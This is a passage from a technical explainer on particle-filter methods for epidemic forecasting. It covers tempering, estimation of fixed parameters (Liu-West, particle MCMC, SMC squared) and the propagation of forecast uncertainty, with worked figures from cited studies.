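Tempering, or staging, introduces a surprising count gradually. The filter raises the likelihood of the count to a small power, resamples, moves the particles, and repeats until the powers add up to one. If the log weights have a variance of 9, using a third of the log-likelihood at a time reduces the variance to about 1 in each of three stages. The effective sample size at each stage is then about 37% of the number of particles. The moves between stages are essential because resampling only copies existing values.

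*Efficient real-time monitoring of an emerging influenza epidemic* (Birrell and colleagues, 2016) tested staging on a simulated epidemic with seven age groups, modelled on the 2009 influenza pandemic in England. On day 83 of the simulation, a public health intervention abruptly changes how cases are reported. Because the epidemic equations contain no randomness and the unknowns are all fixed parameters, particles copied during resampling would stay identical, so the filter uses short MCMC runs to separate them.

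Without staging, the filter agreed closely with a full MCMC analysis when the data followed a stable pattern, but the two diverged after day 83. They agreed again by about day 100 when the filter had counts of confirmed cases, but the filter didn't recover when it relied on noisier counts of doctor visits.

A high effective sample size could hide a loss of variety. If the MCMC runs move the copies only slightly, the particles are all different and have nearly equal weights, but they remain in tight clusters around a few parents. Birrell and colleagues therefore kept moving the particles until those with the same parent were hardly more alike than those with different parents.

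With the strictest version of this rule, the staged filter matched the full MCMC analysis of confirmed cases from day 87 on. Without staging, the filter using the same rule still didn't match it on day 120. The improvement took a lot of computation, because every MCMC move recalculates the fit to the whole series of data. With the noisier data, one day required more than 400 proposed moves before the researchers changed how the filter handled the dispersion parameters.

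*Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) expresses doubt that staging prevents collapse when the data inform a very large number of quantities.

### Larger steps and more particles

The most direct remedy for an abrupt change is to let a few particles take large steps. Suppose 99% of steps still have a standard deviation of 0.025, but 1% have a standard deviation of 0.5. On the day R_t drops to 0.8, about 30 of 100,000 particles will land within 0.05 of the true value, and the filter can copy them. Jump and regime-switching models use the same principle.

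The large steps make the filter more sensitive to errors in the data. In the small outbreak, if a public holiday cut one day's reports from 90 to 48, about 85% of the weight would go to particles that had taken a large step. The observation model therefore has to allow for holidays and backlogs. Large steps also widen the forecast, because there are no counts yet to remove particles that took unwarranted large steps. After three weeks, the standard deviation of R_t is about 0.26, compared with 0.115 for the ordinary random walk.

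Adding particles is simpler, but it helps mainly when the existing set covers the right values with too few particles. In the example, increasing the number of particles from 100,000 to a million raises the largest downward step from about 0.11 to 0.12. In models that simulate every infection and recovery, each particle also takes longer to run as the epidemic grows. Lewis and colleagues avoid much of this extra computation by using a particle filter while numbers are small and a Kalman filter once every group in the model has an estimated mean of at least 10 people. In one slow-growing simulated epidemic, a Kalman filter alone took 1.3 seconds, compared with 166 seconds for a particle filter, but the Kalman filter underestimated the reproduction number.

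If a policy changes suddenly on a known date, the sensible choice is to allow larger steps in the transmission rate around that date. This places particles near the new rate without making the filter more sensitive to noise for the rest of the year.

### Models with individuals and networks

Whether an individual-level model causes degeneracy depends largely on the data. If the filter has to match which people or farms fell ill, almost no random simulation will fit. Welding and Neal (2019), in *Real time analysis of epidemic data*, faced this problem with the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Cumbria, which had 893 confirmed infected farms. Whenever inspectors detected the disease on a farm, any particle in which that farm was still healthy contradicted the data. An ordinary particle filter would have lost most of its particles this way.

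Welding and Neal's filter instead changes each particle's past so that every detected farm has an earlier infection date. These changes introduce a small bias when some farms are more likely than others to infect each other, so the filter then applies MCMC moves. The moves take nearly all the computing time, although separate processors can handle different particles. The researchers aimed for an overnight analysis, which is fast enough for decisions about the next day's culling but much slower than a simple bootstrap filter.

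Sun, Richard and colleagues (2022) had an easier task in *Analysis of COVID-19 Spread in Tokyo through an Agent-Based Model*, because their model follows individuals but has no contact network, and the filter compares only three totals with the data: people in treatment, people who have recovered after treatment, and deaths. They used 50,000 or 100,000 particles and resampled when the effective sample size fell below a tenth of the particle count, or after 15 days without resampling.

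Two runs with identical settings and 100,000 particles gave very similar curves for R_t over most of the 17 months to August 2021. Small differences appeared in September 2020, in February and early March 2021, and in August 2021, around times when the filter was resampling more often. Sun and colleagues explain that after an abrupt change, or when the model is inaccurate, only a few particles behave correctly. Their copies then resemble each other for several days, so the filter is less able to follow another rapid change and the results depend more on chance.

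The differences might have been larger with stricter weighting. Sun and colleagues chose large observation errors by trial, including a standard deviation of 2,000 for the number of recovered patients. The allowed error for people in treatment also grows when that number changes quickly. This protects the filter from collapse when the risk is greatest, but it also gives the data less weight just when transmission may be changing.

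In *Stochastic network epidemic model and particle filter*, Ul Haq and Richard (2026) built variety into the selection rule. Their model places people on a square grid, where each person can infect only four neighbours. They applied it to weekly influenza reports from four Japanese prefectures between July 2024 and December 2025, using 1,400 particles. Each week, the filter keeps the half of the particles closest to the reported count. It duplicates the closer half of those and replaces each of the others with two particles, one with a slightly higher transmission rate and one with a slightly lower rate.

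If fewer than 15% of the selected particles are within about 5% of the count, the filter changes all their transmission rates by up to 2 in either direction, instead of up to 0.15. In Okinawa, this happened in weeks 26 and 27. These larger changes are like the occasional large steps in a random walk, except that they happen only after a poor fit.

This filter cannot collapse onto a single particle, because it always keeps half of them. But since that share is fixed, a very informative count eliminates no more particles than a noisy one, so the spread of the particles no longer follows from the probability of the data. A well-calibrated 50% interval for new observations would contain only about half of them, but in Okinawa almost all the reported counts fell inside the 50% intervals, which Ul Haq and Richard take as a sign of reliable uncertainty. The filter had also used each count to produce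 the interval for that count, so the result is weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

In their simulated tests with 400 particles, more detailed data were harder to match. When the filter compared total infections every five time steps, its average error in that total was 0.5%. When it compared the number of infections at each distance from the first case, that error rose to 12.8%. Part of the difference arises because the first version selects particles using the same total on which its error is measured. The errors in the transmission rate were much closer, at 0.071 and 0.081.

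Even with varied particles, the estimates for Niigata lagged sudden rises in influenza by one to two weeks. Ul Haq and Richard attribute this lag mainly to the grid, on which infected people never move and anyone infected by a neighbour can infect at most three others. Higher transmission rates cannot overcome that limit, so the remedy would have to be a different contact network.

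## Estimating fixed parameters at the same time

The mean infectious period, the share of infections reported and the step size σ are normally constant in the model. Unlike β_t, they receive no random steps, so resampling steadily reduces the number of distinct values. In the earlier example, where 10,000 particles had only about 20 distinct ancestors 100 days back, only about 20 values of the infectious period would remain, all drawn before the first count. The interval for the infectious period would be much too narrow.

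The counts also contain little direct information about these constants. When everyone is susceptible, an infectious period of 5 days with a β_t of 0.36 gives an R_t of 1.8, and so does a period of 6 days with a β_t of 0.30. Growth differs slightly between the two, but small changes in β_t can offset much of the difference. The step size is even harder to estimate, because nobody observes the steps. In *Sequential Bayesian inference for stochastic epidemic models of cumulative incidence*, Whitaker, Golightly and colleagues (2024) tracked a simulated ten-day outbreak, and their estimate of the parameter controlling σ hardly moved from its prior (the distribution assumed before any data).

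A forecaster can avoid the problem by taking the constants from published studies, but the forecast then omits the uncertainty in those constants. The alternatives differ mainly in how they generate new values of a constant and how much of the case history they must reprocess to do so.

### Artificial drift and the Liu-West filter

The easiest solution is to treat the constant as if it changed over time. Each day, the program adds a small random amount to every particle's infectious period, just as it does to log β_t. This separates the copies with almost no extra computation.

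As with regularisation, however, the noise adds uncertainty that has no basis in the data, a drawback that Temfack and Wyse mention in their review. Informative counts limit the growth in variance, but the estimate never settles because the filter treats old counts as evidence about a parameter value that has since changed.

Liu and West (2001) solved the problem of growing variance by pulling every value slightly towards the mean before adding the noise:

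θ_new = α × θ_old + (1 − α) × θ̄ + h × √V × ε, with α = √(1 − h²)

Here θ is the constant, θ̄ and V are its mean and variance among the particles, and ε is a standard normal draw. The pull reduces the variance to α²V and the noise adds h²V, so the total is V again. With several constants, V becomes a matrix, and the noise preserves the correlations between them.

Users set h through a discount factor δ, with h² = 1 − ((3δ − 1) / 2δ)². Liu and West recommend values of δ between 0.95 and 0.99. When δ is 0.99, α is 0.995 and h is 0.10. If the mean infectious period is 5 days with a standard deviation of 1, a particle at 7 days moves to 6.99 and then receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When δ is 0.95, the same particle moves to 6.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.23.

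The formula preserves the mean and variance but not the shape of the distribution. Suppose the evidence so far favours an infectious period of either 4 or 6 days. After another 100 days without informative counts, the two groups of particles would be centred on 4.4 and 5.6 days and would overlap enough to form a single peak at 5. The filter also changes a particle's infectious period without changing the infections it has already simulated under the old value. The daily changes are small, but the particle's history gradually stops matching its parameters.

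Temfack and Wyse tested the Liu-West filter on a single simulated 60-day epidemic in a population of 500,000. The filter took about nine minutes to run. It consistently overestimated the recovery rate, and so underestimated the infectious period. Its intervals were also wider and less stable than those of their own method, which agreed closely with a three-hour reference calculation. They give the number of particles as 10,000 in one place and 20,000 in another. More particles would probably have made the intervals more stable, but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

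### Running totals and particle learning

If a forecaster could see every recovery, estimating the recovery rate would be easy. It is the number of recoveries divided by the total number of days that people spent infectious. Every particle contains a complete simulated epidemic, so the program can do this calculation inside each one. In the model that Whitaker and colleagues use, the number of recoveries in each short time step follows a Poisson distribution. With a gamma distribution as the prior, the recovery rate given a particle's history is

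recovery rate ~ Gamma(a + recoveries so far, b + infectious person-days so far)

where a and b come from the prior. After each resampling, the program updates the two totals and draws a new recovery rate from this distribution. With a = 10 and b = 50, a particle with 180 recoveries in 1,000 person-days would draw values around 190/1,050, or 0.18 a day, which corresponds to an infectious period of 5.5 days.

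The filter can estimate σ from similar totals, using only the number of steps and the sum of the squared changes in log β_t. If the reports are a binomial share of infections, it can estimate the reporting share from only total reports and total infections. The computing time for an update therefore doesn't grow with the length of the series.

Storvik described this approach in 2002 and later used it with colleagues to estimate the Norwegian step size. It is also central to particle learning, a family of filters that Dukic, Lopes and Polson (2012) applied to influenza, using an SEIR model and Google Flu Trends data.

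However, many parameters have no such formula, including the dispersion k of the negative binomial distribution. Whitaker and colleagues therefore use the Liu-West method for k and for the reporting share that goes with it.

A more basic problem is that resampling copies the totals along with the particles. As the epidemic grows, each new parameter draw stays closer to the value implied by the inherited totals. After 10,000 recoveries, a particle's draws differ from one another by only about 1%, so redrawing restores very little variety. The number of distinct early histories behind the totals also falls exponentially as the series gets longer.

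Whitaker and colleagues reduce the waste of particles by steering the simulated infections towards the next count. At each short time step, the program compares that count with the number of reports the particle is likely to produce, and raises or lowers its event rates accordingly. The weights then correct for this interference. Even so, they needed a large number of particles for real data:

| Data | Particles | Run time on 20 processor cores |
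|---|---|---|
| Simulated influenza, 10 daily counts | 1 million | 16 minutes |
| Ebola in Sierra Leone, 53 weekly counts | 4 million | 5.3 hours |
| COVID-19 in New York, 25 weekly counts | 4 million | 49 minutes |

Accuracy improved little beyond 50,000 particles for the simulated outbreak. The Ebola analysis needed at least 4 million to keep enough distinct values of the reporting parameters, the ones without a usable formula. Adding one new weekly count took about six minutes, fast enough for weekly surveillance.

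Whitaker and colleagues also fitted both real epidemics with MCMC and a different transmission model. Most parameter estimates agreed with the particle filter's, but MCMC gave a higher dispersion k for Ebola and a lower one for New York. Because the transmission models differed too, we can't tell from these results whether the Liu-West step caused the disagreement. With the Ebola data, the filter's estimate of the reporting share remained almost as uncertain as the prior.

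### Refitting the whole series

Particle MCMC avoids the loss of values by keeping the constants outside the filter. It starts with one set of values and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a new set of values, for example by changing the current set slightly.
2. Run a complete particle filter with the proposed values, from the first day to today, to estimate the likelihood of all the counts.
3. Accept the proposal or keep the current set, depending on the ratio of their likelihoods and prior probabilities.

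If the current set has a log-likelihood of −300 and an otherwise equally plausible proposal has −302, the program accepts the proposal with probability e^(−2), or about 14%. The accepted sets, each counted once for every round it stays current, form a sample from the distribution of the constants. Because the filter's likelihood estimate is unbiased, the method targets the correct distribution even with a modest number of particles.

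A noisy likelihood estimate can still make particle MCMC very slow. Suppose a filter run happens to overestimate the log-likelihood of the current parameter set by 6. An equally good proposal with an accurate estimate then has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being accepted, so the search may stay at the same parameter values for hundreds of filter runs. More particles reduce the noise but make each run longer. In Temfack and Wyse's test of the Liu-West filter, the reference calculation was a particle MCMC run with 10,000 proposals. It took three hours for 60 days of counts and would have to be repeated in full for each new count.

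Iterated filtering also runs through the whole series many times, but it searches for the single set of constants with the highest likelihood. On the first pass, every particle carries its own values, and the program perturbs them each day as if they were drifting. The values that survive resampling become the starting values for the next pass, which uses smaller perturbations. Perturbations that begin at 10% and shrink by 5% with each pass are below 1% after 50 passes. The artificial drift distorts the early passes, but its effect fades as the perturbations shrink.

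Researchers have used iterated filtering on cholera, measles and Ebola, among other diseases. Like the bootstrap filter, it needs only a program that can simulate the epidemic. It produces a best estimate without an interval, so the forecaster needs further runs to find which other values fit almost as well. This makes iterated filtering better suited to building and comparing models than to daily forecasting.

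### Moving the values only when necessary

A third approach keeps many possible sets of values for the constants and reweights them every day. It reprocesses the past data only when too few sets still have substantial weight. Birrell and colleagues used this approach in the simulated influenza pandemic described in the previous section. Because their SEIR equations have no randomness, the program can calculate the likelihood of each set without running a particle filter.

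Birrell and colleagues tried two kinds of proposal for the short MCMC runs that separate copied particles. One makes a small change to the particle's current values. The other draws new values from a normal distribution fitted to all the particles, which separates copies quickly but works badly when the true distribution is far from normal. Just after the simulated intervention on day 83, the program accepted only 1–2% of the second kind, compared with 15–20% from day 87 on. The final version of the method combines both kinds of proposal.

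They measured how far the resulting distributions were from those of a full MCMC analysis, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By day 120, with data on confirmed cases, the original versions of the filter had divergences between 2.1 and 16.3. Repeated runs of the full MCMC analysis generally differed from each other by less than 0.12. The improved, staged filter reached 0.08 with its strictest settings.

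The full MCMC analysis was not always a reliable reference. In the first days after the intervention, with the noisier data on doctor visits, it explored only part of the plausible range for two of the parameters, while the filter's particles covered all of it. A filter starts with particles spread across distant values, whereas a single MCMC run has to move between them.

A full MCMC analysis of all 245 days took almost four hours on a desktop computer with eight processors. The improved filter was faster even on day 84, its slowest day, and took almost no time on days when it didn't need to move the particles. But it ran on 255 processors, and Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced MCMC methods could have narrowed the gap. The filter's more lasting advantage is that its daily run time fell as data accumulated, while MCMC's rose.

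In the test, the reporting rate and dispersion changed on day 83, and the filter was given that date in advance through a model with new parameters for the period after it. In a real outbreak, the model would have no parameter for an unannounced change in reporting. Birrell and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the effective sample size, which can warn that the model no longer fits.

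### SMC squared

When β_t follows a random walk, one set of constants can produce many different epidemics, so calculating its likelihood takes a particle filter. SMC squared therefore gives every set of constants, or parameter particle, its own filter with a few hundred simulated epidemics. When a new count arrives, the program does the following:

1. Move each inner filter forward by one day.
2. Multiply the weight of each parameter particle by the average weight of its simulated epidemics, which estimates the probability of the new count under those constants.
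3. If the effective sample size of the parameter particles is below half their number, resample them together with their inner filters.
4. After resampling, propose new constants for each parameter particle, run a new filter from the first day to today, and accept or reject the proposal as in particle MCMC.

On most days, only the first two steps are necessary, and the program updates the previous day's result. The fourth step requires the most computation. On day 300, making five proposals for a parameter particle takes 1,500 days of simulation instead of one day.

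In *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for Online Inference in Stochastic Epidemic Models*, Temfack and Wyse (2025) limit this computation by running the new filters over only a fixed number of recent days. An 80-day window reduces the 1,500 days to about 400, and the computation stops growing as the epidemic continues. This assumes that the older counts support the current and proposed constants about equally well, which is a strong assumption because early growth may contain much of the evidence about the infectious period.

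They tested the method on two simulated 100-day epidemics, using 400 parameter particles with 200 simulated epidemics each. They used stratified resampling, citing among others a 2014 comparison of particle filters for tracking an epidemic by Sheinson, Niemi and Meiring. The first test had a constant transmission rate and a population of 6,000. In the second, the rate rose and fell in a population of 200,000. A 20-day window made the program 1.7 times faster in the first test and 3.2 times faster in the second. With an 80-day window, the gains were only 2% and 6%, because the window covered most of the series.

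The short window did little visible harm to the estimates. In the first test, where the true recovery rate was 0.2, the estimate was 0.209 with a 20-day window and 0.210 with the full history. The 95% interval for the rate of leaving the exposed compartment was 38% wider with the short window, but the intervals for the transmission and recovery rates were somewhat narrower. Random differences between runs could explain this mixed result.

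The second test is weaker evidence that the method can estimate the infectious period. The true recovery rate was 0.143 a day, and Temfack and Wyse chose a narrow prior, with a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.01, because this rate is strongly correlated with β_t. The final estimate was 0.141, but the prior mean was already almost exactly right. They also limited σ to values between 0.05 and 0.15. The upper limit may have affected the estimate of 0.136, whose interval reached 0.148.

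The analysis of the Irish COVID-19 epidemic used 1,000 parameter particles, 500 simulated epidemics for each and an 80-day window. Processing 365 daily counts took less than five hours on a desktop computer, an average of under 50 seconds for each day of data. The estimated mean infectious period was 5.4 days, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 6.1, within the prior's range of 4.5 to 7.5 days. The estimates agreed with those from an earlier particle MCMC analysis of the same epidemic.

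They also split the year into four parts and started each run from the results of the previous one. The estimates of cases and R_t hardly changed, which is encouraging for surveillance, where data arrive in batches.

### Replacing the inner filter

Temfack and Wyse replaced the particle filter inside each parameter particle with an ensemble Kalman filter, in a paper first released in December 2025 and published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in May 2026. Like a particle filter, an ensemble Kalman filter simulates many epidemics, but it moves all of them towards the new count instead of copying some and dropping others. How far it moves each hidden quantity depends on how closely that quantity varies with the predicted count. It then estimates the probability of the count by treating the prediction as a normal distribution.

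This usually gives a less noisy likelihood estimate than a particle filter with the same number of simulations. However, the estimate is biased because real predictions are not exactly normal, and running more simulations can't remove that bias. Temfack and Wyse reduce one source of error by recalculating the expected noise in the counts each day from the simulated infections, although this can overstate the uncertainty when there are very few cases.

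They compared the two versions on three simulated epidemics, with 1,000 parameter particles and 200 simulations in each inner filter. The figures are averages over five runs, with the particle filter version first in each pair:

| Simulated epidemic | Run time in minutes | Mean absolute error in β_t | Mean absolute error in R_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, surge and mild resurgence | 38 and 8 | 0.044 and 0.043 | 0.30 and 0.31 |
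| 100 days, slow decline | 65 and 11 | 0.032 and 0.033 | 0.27 and 0.23 |
| 100 days, repeated waves | 63 and 9 | 0.049 and 0.047 | 0.31 and 0.28 |

The ensemble version was five to seven times faster with almost the same accuracy. The two versions gave slightly different estimates of σ in the second and third epidemics, but this had little effect on the estimated path of β_t. Increasing the number of simulations in each inner filter from 50 to 800 made the first test about five times slower and barely changed the estimates, so a small number seems sufficient.

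The researchers then fitted daily mpox cases in the United States from May to December 2022. The ensemble version took about 16 minutes and the particle filter version nearly two and a half hours, but their estimates were very similar. The mean incubation period was 5.3 days (95% interval 4.6 to 6.2) and the mean infectious period was 18.2 days (15.2 to 22.2).

The choice of observation model mattered more here than the choice of inner filter. With a Poisson distribution for the daily counts, the estimates became unstable and the parameter particles lost their variety. When the noise in the model is too small, ordinary reporting errors look like strong evidence for particular parameter values.

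Temfack and Wyse describe the ensemble version as sequential but "not fully 'online'", because every round of proposals still goes back to the first day. It could use the same fixed window as their earlier method, but this would add a second approximation.

### Choosing between updating and refitting

The table roughly compares how much computation each method needs when a new count arrives on day 300. One unit is one simulated epidemic moving forward by one day. The comparison assumes 10,000 particles for the single filters and for iterated filtering, which makes 50 passes. Particle MCMC uses 10,000 proposals with 1,000 particles each, and SMC squared uses 1,000 parameter particles with 200 simulations each and five proposals.

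| Method | Use of earlier data | Units of simulation on day 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial drift, Liu-West | Updates yesterday's particles | 10,000 |
| Running totals | Updates yesterday's particles and totals | 10,000 |
| Iterated filtering | Refits the whole series | 150 million |
| Particle MCMC | Refits the whole series | 3 billion |
| SMC squared, with either inner filter | Updates on most days, rereads the whole series when it moves the constants | 200,000 or about 300 million |
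| SMC squared with an 80-day window | Updates on most days, rereads 80 days when it moves the constants | 200,000 or about 80 million |

The first two figures are optimistic, because Whitaker and colleagues needed 4 million particles for some of their data. Even with that many particles, an update would take far less work than a refit.

For a single national series, the forecaster doesn't need to re-estimate the constants every day, because after several months one more count barely changes the estimated infectious period. A sensible routine is to run particle MCMC once a week, draw about 100 sets of constants from the result, and run an ordinary filter every day for each set. Temfack and Wyse also use 100 draws when they combine the uncertainty in the constants with the uncertainty in the hidden state. SMC squared is more useful when there are many regions to fit or when the estimates are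 still changing quickly, as they do early in an outbreak.

Rereading the full history is a disadvantage if a parameter assumed to be fixed has changed. For example, if a new variant shortens the infectious period, a fit to the whole series gives a value between the old and new ones. The forecaster should then use a separate infectious period for each variant, or restart the estimate from the date when the new variant became dominant.

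## Carrying uncertainty into the forecast

On the day of the last count, the filter's particles represent the state of the epidemic and the uncertainty about it. To make a forecast, the program keeps simulating them day by day but stops weighting and resampling, because there are no later counts to compare them with.

### From particles to intervals

Suppose a particle in a renewal model has an R_t of 1.10. Its random step for tomorrow is −0.02, which brings R_t to 1.08. If the weighted sum of its recent infections is 100, the expected number of new infections is 108, and the program draws a random number around that, say 115. It then calculates the expected number of reports from the particle's past infections. If that is 96, it might draw a count of 103 from the observation model. The next day starts from an R_t of 1.08 and a history that includes the 115 infections.

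Plank and colleagues use 100,000 particles and draw one count from each particle for each day. The median of each day's counts is the central forecast, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval. If the program skipped resampling after the last observed count, it must use the particles' weights to calculate the median and percentiles. To forecast hospital admissions, Plank and colleagues also give each particle its own random future path for the share of cases that lead to admission.

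Forecasts that cover several days together should be calculated from each particle's whole path, not from the percentiles for single days. For a weekly total, the program adds up the seven daily counts within each particle and then takes percentiles of the totals. Adding up the seven daily upper limits would give too high a limit, because reporting noise rarely pushes the count up on all seven days. Steyn and colleagues also use whole paths to estimate the probability of elimination, as the share of particles with no new infections over the next 28 days. For New Zealand on 4 June 2020, they estimated 84%, assuming no infected travellers arrived.

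### Sources of spread

The projected counts differ between particles for five reasons. The particles start from different states, meaning different infection numbers and values of R_t, and may have different values of fixed parameters such as σ. After the last count, their transmission rates take different random steps. Even particles with the same R_t produce different numbers of infections by chance, and the reported counts scatter around the number expected from those infections. More data on the past would reduce the uncertainty about the current state and the fixed parameters, but would not remove the other three sources.

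Forecasters sometimes leave out chance in infection. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, studied its effect in a model where each infected person infects a random number of others. They fitted the model to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong and forecast from day 60, holding the transmission parameter constant at 0.38 or 0.83, the ends of its 95% interval. Including chance made the forecast uncertainty about 1.3 times as large. They call the uncertainty without chance a drastic underestimate, which seems too strong for a factor of 1.3.

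Chance matters far more at the start of an outbreak, when a few more or fewer infections can greatly change its later course. Penn and colleagues simulated the Hong Kong epidemic from the first day with high transmission and found that it could have died out or grown to more than six times its actual size. A particle filter includes this randomness only if its epidemic model draws infections at random.

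### How the spread grows

The mean generation time, T, is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. When R_t is close to 1, the daily growth rate of infections is approximately (R_t − 1) / T. Adding up the growth over a horizon of h days gives

log(infections on day h) ≈ log(infections today) + [(R_1 − 1) + (R_2 − 1) + … + (R_h − 1)] / T

An error in today's R_t affects every term in the sum, so its effect on the logarithm of infections grows in proportion to the horizon h. If the error in R_t has standard deviation s, the resulting error in the logarithm has standard deviation s × h / T.

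Future drift builds up differently. The random step on the first day changes all h terms, the step on the second day changes h − 1 of them, and the last step changes only one. The steps are independent, so the variance of the sum is σ² × (h² + (h − 1)² + … + 1), or approximately σ² × h³ / 3. Taking the square root and dividing by T gives

standard deviation from drift ≈ σ × h^1.5 / (T × √3)

With the New Zealand values of σ = 0.025 and T = 3.3 days, this standard deviation is about 0.08 on the log scale after 7 days, 0.23 after 14 and 0.42 after 21. At 21 days, drift alone gives a 95% range from 0.44 to 2.3 times the median.

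Random variation in the number of infections gives a forecast of daily infections h days ahead a relative standard deviation of roughly √(h / I) / T, where I is the number of infections a day and T is the mean generation time in days. Over h days, the number of infections varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(I × h). When R_t is near 1, each extra infection starts a chain that adds about 1/T infections a day from then on, so the standard deviation of daily infections is about √(I × h) / T. Dividing this by I gives the relative standard deviation.

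The table combines these sources for an epidemic with R_t near 1, 100 infections a day, all of them reported, and a dispersion of k = 100. The standard deviation of today's R_t is 0.06, as in the earlier comparison of step sizes:

| Source | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in today's R_t | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Future drift in R_t | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Chance in infection | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
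| Noise in reporting | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All four together | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The figures are standard deviations of the logarithm of a daily count, and their combined value is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the median is 100 reports a day, the 95% interval runs from about 65 to 154 after one week and from 31 to 325 after three.

In the first week, reporting noise and the error in today's R_t matter most. Reporting the interval for expected reports, without drawing the counts, would make the 7-day interval about a quarter too narrow but would hardly change the 21-day interval. Drift adds more uncertainty than the error in today's R_t after about 3 × (s / σ)² days, or 17 days here. With 10,000 infections a day, random variation in transmission would add only about 0.01 at every horizon, so a large epidemic is not much easier to forecast three weeks ahead than a smaller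 one.

These formulas are approximations that assume R_t stays near 1, the errors are independent, σ and T are known, and immunity doesn't build up noticeably during the forecast. The growth formula becomes less accurate as R_t moves away from 1. With New Zealand's generation times, for example, an R_t of 1.5 gives a daily growth rate of about 0.13, but the formula gives 0.15. The table also leaves out uncertainty about the current number of infections.

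Reporting delays have a fairly small effect on the formulas. If reports arrive about six days after infection, a count 14 days ahead reflects infections only 8 days ahead. But the latest counts also contain little information about R_t over the past six days, so the model still has to project growth over about 14 days.

### Three rules for future transmission

After the last count, the forecaster can let R_t keep drifting, hold it at its last value or pull it towards a long-run average. Plank and colleagues let it drift, using the same random walk as in the filter. If the forecaster holds R_t constant instead, each particle keeps its own final value, so the forecast includes uncertainty about the current R_t but not about how it will change.

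The table compares the rules in the same example, counting only the error in today's R_t and its future changes. The pull towards an R_t of 1 has a time scale of 35 days, the value that Drennan and colleagues used for influenza. The last column shows where the median would be if R_t were 1.2 today:

| Rule | Spread at 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | Median infections after 21 days, compared with today |
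|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep drifting | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 3.6 times |
| Hold constant | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 3.6 times |
| Pull towards 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 2.6 times |

The three rules give nearly the same forecasts one week ahead, so good forecasts at that range are little help in determining which rule is right. Three weeks ahead, the drifting rule's interval is about 50% wider on the log scale than the constant rule's. Holding R_t constant is reasonable for a few days, but epidemics are rarely stable enough to justify it beyond about a week.

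Pulling R_t towards 1 has some basis, since Penn and colleagues argue that immunity, behaviour and interventions tend to keep transmission close to that level. But the speed of the pull matters. The rule that Storvik and colleagues fitted in Norway closes almost half of the gap between R_t and 1 within a day. With a generation time of 3.3 days, an epidemic with an R_t of 1.2 today would grow by only about 8% before levelling off. A three-week forecast based on this rule would leave out most of the current growth.

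Steyn and colleagues suggest that ignoring this pull may have made their forecasts too uncertain. They projected New Zealand's cases four weeks ahead in 2024 with a random walk on log R_t, and every later count fell inside the 95% intervals. This is weak evidence that the intervals were too wide, because all the counts came from one stretch of the epidemic. An error in the forecast transmission rate shifts the predicted counts for neighbouring days in the same direction, so well-calibrated intervals will often contain every count in such a stretch and occasionally miss many.

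### Forecasting near a peak

In an SEIR model, the susceptible population shrinks faster in particles with faster growth, which limits how far the particles' forecasts diverge. Suppose that 80% of the population is susceptible and 0.5% catches the disease each day. One particle has an R_t of 1.1 today and another has 1.3, with β_t constant in both. If the susceptible share stayed at 80%, infections after three weeks would be 1.9 times today's level in the first particle and 6.7 times in the second.

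With that loss included, a rough calculation gives factors of 1.1 and 2.7. The first particle's infections peak after about 13 days and the second's after about 19. Including the loss lowers both forecasts and narrows the ratio between them from 3.6 to 2.4. A renewal model with a random walk on R_t leaves out this effect, so near the peak of a large wave its median will tend to be too high and its upper limit much too high.

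The SEIR forecast interval is too narrow if every particle has the same reporting fraction, because the number of people still susceptible then varies little between particles. Using different reporting fractions increases the variation in the predicted date and height of the peak.

The daily medians also misrepresent the peak. Particles peak on different days, so some are falling while others are still rising, and the curve of daily medians is usually flatter than any single particle's epidemic. To estimate its highest likely demand, a hospital should find the peak within each particle and then take percentiles of those peaks.

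### Fixing the step size or the generation time

To include uncertainty about fixed parameters, Steyn and colleagues pool the results of 100 filters, each with its own set of values from particle MCMC. They point out that this generally gives greater uncertainty about the hidden state than using one fixed set of values. In a forecast, each particle keeps its own σ after the last count.

Their New Zealand example from 2024 shows how much σ matters. They estimated it at 0.074 on the log scale, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.132. With a mean generation time of 6.5 days, the drift formula gives these spreads four weeks ahead:

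| σ | Standard deviation of log infections from drift | 95% range around the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.043 | 0.57 | one third to 3 times |
| 0.074 | 0.97 | one seventh to 7 times |
| 0.132 | 1.74 | one thirtieth to 30 times |

The larger ranges take R_t well away from 1, so they are rough. Still, a forecaster who fixed σ at the low end would report far too narrow an interval if the true value were near the middle. Averaging over all plausible values makes the 95% range on the log scale only about 8% wider than fixing σ at 0.074. In this example, estimating σ from the data therefore matters more than averaging over the remaining uncertainty.

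In *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number*, Steyn and Parag (2025) tested the effect on estimates of R_t, the starting point of a forecast. One method they tested, EpiEstim, assumes that R_t has been constant over a recent window, usually seven days. In a simulated epidemic where R_t rose and fell in a regular wave, EpiEstim's 95% intervals contained the true R_t on only 8.9% of days. Averaging over windows from 1 to 30 days, weighted by how well each predicted the data, raised this to 81.1%. For EpiFilter, which has a step size like σ, the figure rose from 81.1% to 92.2%.

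Here too, much of the improvement probably came from finding a better value. Steyn and Parag's fit to the 2021 Delta outbreak in Auckland gave almost all the probability to a two-day window for EpiEstim. With the usual setting, EpiEstim's central estimate of R_t rose above 1 on 30 September, 17 days later than with the averaged version. A forecast that held R_t at the usual estimate would have projected falling cases for most of the second half of September, although the outbreak kept growing until mid-November.

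The generation time is harder to estimate from case counts. For simplicity, Steyn and colleagues treat its distribution as fixed in their examples, which makes the interval for R_t too narrow. If infections grow at 0.10 a day, R_t is about 1.4 with a mean generation time of 3.3 days and about 1.6 with 5 days. Steyn and Parag found that a wrong serial interval, the time between the symptoms of linked cases, biases R_t in this way, although less when R_t is near 1.
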